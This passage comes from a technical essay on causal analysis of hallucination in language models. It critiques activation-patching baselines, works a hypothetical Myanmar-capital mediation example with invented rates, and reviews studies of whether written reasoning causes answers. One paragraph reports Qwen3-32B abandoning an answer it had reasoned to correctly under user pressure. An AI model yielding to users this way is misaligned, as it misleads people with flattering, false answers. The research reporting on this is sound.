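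According to the counts in Akarlar's appendix, 297 of 540 ordinary completions across the 27 prompts were false, or 55 percent. On the eight prompts used in the patching experiment, only 5 of 48 unpatched answers were correct, so false answers were probably even more common there. The mean corruption rate of 68.5 percent with patching may be little or no higher than the rate without it.

The comparison of steps supports this suspicion. It includes patches made at the end of the prompt, before the software samples the first word, when the correct and false runs have identical states. Such a patch replaces a vector with itself, yet Akarlar reports a corruption rate of 58 to 67 percent at every step, including this one. These runs must have become false because the software sampled new words.

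A better baseline for corruption would keep the first token of the correct run, patch in that run's own vector and sample the rest again. The baseline for correction would do the same with a false run. Comparing the difference between patched and baseline rates in the two directions would show whether corruption really is easier.

Akarlar also found that patching four steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent, and takes this as a sign that leaving the false region requires sustained intervention. But the corruption rate also rose, from 58.3 to 75.0 percent. With 24 trials in each direction, the longer patch produced five more corrections and four more corruptions, so it helped about equally in both directions.

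Patching after the first token also fails to separate the effect of the written word from that of the internal state. Suppose the false run has written "Yangon", and the researcher replaces the vector at that position, from layer 20 up, with the one from a run that wrote "Naypyidaw". The text still contains "Yangon", and attention heads in the lower layers at later positions still read keys and values computed from it. If the patch fails to correct the answer, the false state may be stable, or the written word may simply still be affecting the output through those lower layers.

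To test for an attractor, a researcher could keep the written text fixed, make small changes to the model's internal state in both true and false runs, and measure whether later states return towards those of the unchanged run. If the attractor around false answers were deeper, the return would be stronger in the false runs. The researcher could also generate many continuations from the same words, as *Cliff Tokens* (2026) did for mathematical reasoning. It studied tokens after which the model's chance of success falls sharply. In 67 to 100 percent of failed attempts, depending on the model and the test, at least one of 64 continuations that kept such a token still reached the right answer.

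A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before any words were written, also predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.776 across all 61 prompts. Within the three largest categories of prompt, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none statistically significant. The probe mostly detected the prompt's category, such as invented treaties, just as other detectors identified the dataset.

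### Crossing the word with the state

To separate the effect of a written word from the effect of the internal state that led to it, a researcher needs to vary the two independently. The states at the prompt don't depend on later words, so the researcher can write each city after both the undated and the dated Myanmar prompts, then add the same question about where the country's parliament meets. The table gives invented rates at which the model wrongly answers Yangon.

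| | "Yangon" written | "Naypyidaw" written |
|---|---|---|
| State from the undated prompt | 80% | 30% |
| State from the dated prompt | 65% | 10% |

Compared with the cell with neither cause of error, the false word alone adds 65 − 10 = 55 points and the state alone adds 30 − 10 = 20 points. The interaction is 80 − 65 − 30 + 10 = −5 points, so the two causes together add slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

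A strong effect of the word doesn't yet mean that it mediates much of the prompt's effect, because that also depends on how often each prompt leads the model to write it. Suppose we consider only answers that name one of the two cities, and the model writes "Yangon" 75 percent of the time after the undated prompt and 25 percent after the dated one. The pure indirect effect of leaving out the date, through the written word, is then

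$$(0.75 - 0.25) \times (65 - 10) = 27.5 \text{ points}.$$

The total effect is 67.5 − 23.75 = 43.75 points, so the word mediates about 63 percent of it. If both prompts led to "Yangon" equally often, the word would mediate none of the effect, even though writing it would still add 55 points.

Sampling one prompt repeatedly, as Akarlar did, fills only one row of the table. The 50-point difference between the two words in the upper row estimates the effect of the word but not the effect of the state. Forcing the words on a single prompt has the same limit. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) forces a correct and an incorrect next token after the same query and compares the resulting activations. Because the tokens are different words, the activations would differ even if the network had no information about which was correct.

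"State" in the table covers everything in the network that comes from the prompt, including the date itself. To test one location, such as the residual stream at "Myanmar" after layer 15, a researcher would patch only that vector and keep the prompt the same.

Sadi and colleagues' result suggests adding a third city, such as Mandalay. If the model then places the parliament in Mandalay, it is probably repeating the last city in the text. If it still answers Yangon, the city written in the text matters less than what the model associates with Myanmar. The researcher should record which city the model names as well as whether the answer is false.

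### Written reasoning as a mediator

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a false statement more chances to affect the result. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), final accuracy was on average 40 percent lower when the first step was wrong. This is a correlation, and the same lack of knowledge could cause both the wrong first step and the wrong answer.

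Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, treated the reasoning as a mediator between the question and the answer. They changed a question, for example from "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to the same question about Neptune, and obtained a chain of reasoning for each version. With $X_0$ and $R_0$ for the original question and its reasoning, and $X_1$ and $R_1$ for the altered ones, their effects are

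$$\text{indirect} = \text{Acc}(X_0, R_0) - \text{Acc}(X_0, R_1), \qquad \text{direct} = \text{Acc}(X_0, R_0) - \text{Acc}(X_1, R_0),$$

where Acc is the share of correct answers. With the original question as the baseline, these are the pure effects with their signs reversed.

On school mathematics problems, swapping the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56.3 points and GPT-4's by only 21.0. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often judged the swapped steps to be wrong and then wrote correct ones. They call a model "faithful" if its answer follows its reasoning, and GPT-4 does worse by that standard. But a small indirect effect of bad reasoning is desirable for preventing false answers.

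The swapped reasoning wasn't necessarily false either. For example, an account of Poseidon and Neptune can be correct without answering a question about Vulcan. A test of false reasoning would keep the topic and change one step from true to false.

The indirect effect also depends on which model wrote the reasoning. On the question set that includes the Poseidon example, the effect for ChatGPT was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's. Paul and colleagues tested the smaller models only with GPT-4's reasoning, so those results may not hold when the smaller models write their own.

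Reasoning and answer can agree without one causing the other. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore changes the written intermediate result and checks whether the answer changes to match. If a model had reached its answer directly from the question, the answer would stay the same, even though it agreed with the original reasoning.

Other experiments insert a false step and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses: a model given the false claim that the Golgi apparatus is the cell's main site of energy production may ignore the claim, correct it or adopt it. The claim reaches the answer only if the model adopts it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length often answer correctly despite an inserted error.

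Models also seem to have trouble recovering from an error when given the chance. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even when told where their reasoning had gone wrong. However, inserting a written statement of low confidence did move them away from the mistaken reasoning.

Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied cases in which Qwen3-32B reasoned its way to the right option but gave a wrong one under pressure from the user. In 84 percent of them, the right option's letter was still the most probable one immediately after the reasoning, so the error must have arisen later, while the model was writing out its answer.

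### Reasoning states without the reasoning text

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested whether the hidden states behind written reasoning can help when the text is absent. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 1,319 school mathematics problems with written reasoning, then asked for the answer alone. Llama's accuracy was 84.6 percent with reasoning and 8.7 percent without it, and Qwen's was 89.2 and 19.8 percent. They patched the state at one reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer prompt.

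At least one patch led to the right answer for more than 99 percent of the problems, including most of those on which the written reasoning had failed. But the experiment included patches at every reasoning token in about half of the layers. A chain of 150 tokens in Llama would allow 2,550 patches. If each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4 percent of the time. The average success rate is more informative, and it ranged from 18 to 35 percent across layers.

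Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single states can contain enough information to solve the problem. However, a patch could also work by making the model start reasoning again, despite the instruction to give only the answer. States from verbs and names worked better than those from numbers, and more often led the model to write out its steps. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked in about 35 percent of cases, compared with about 23 percent for the last quarter. If the states carried the solution, we would expect the later ones to work better, because they follow most of the calculation.

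When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 percent of the patches still gave the right answer. Disturbing the model is therefore sometimes enough to correct it, but the content of the state usually matters. Patching in reasoning states from a different problem would show what that content is. If those states worked equally well, they would be carrying an instruction to reason, and the model would be working out the solution again in the text it then wrote.
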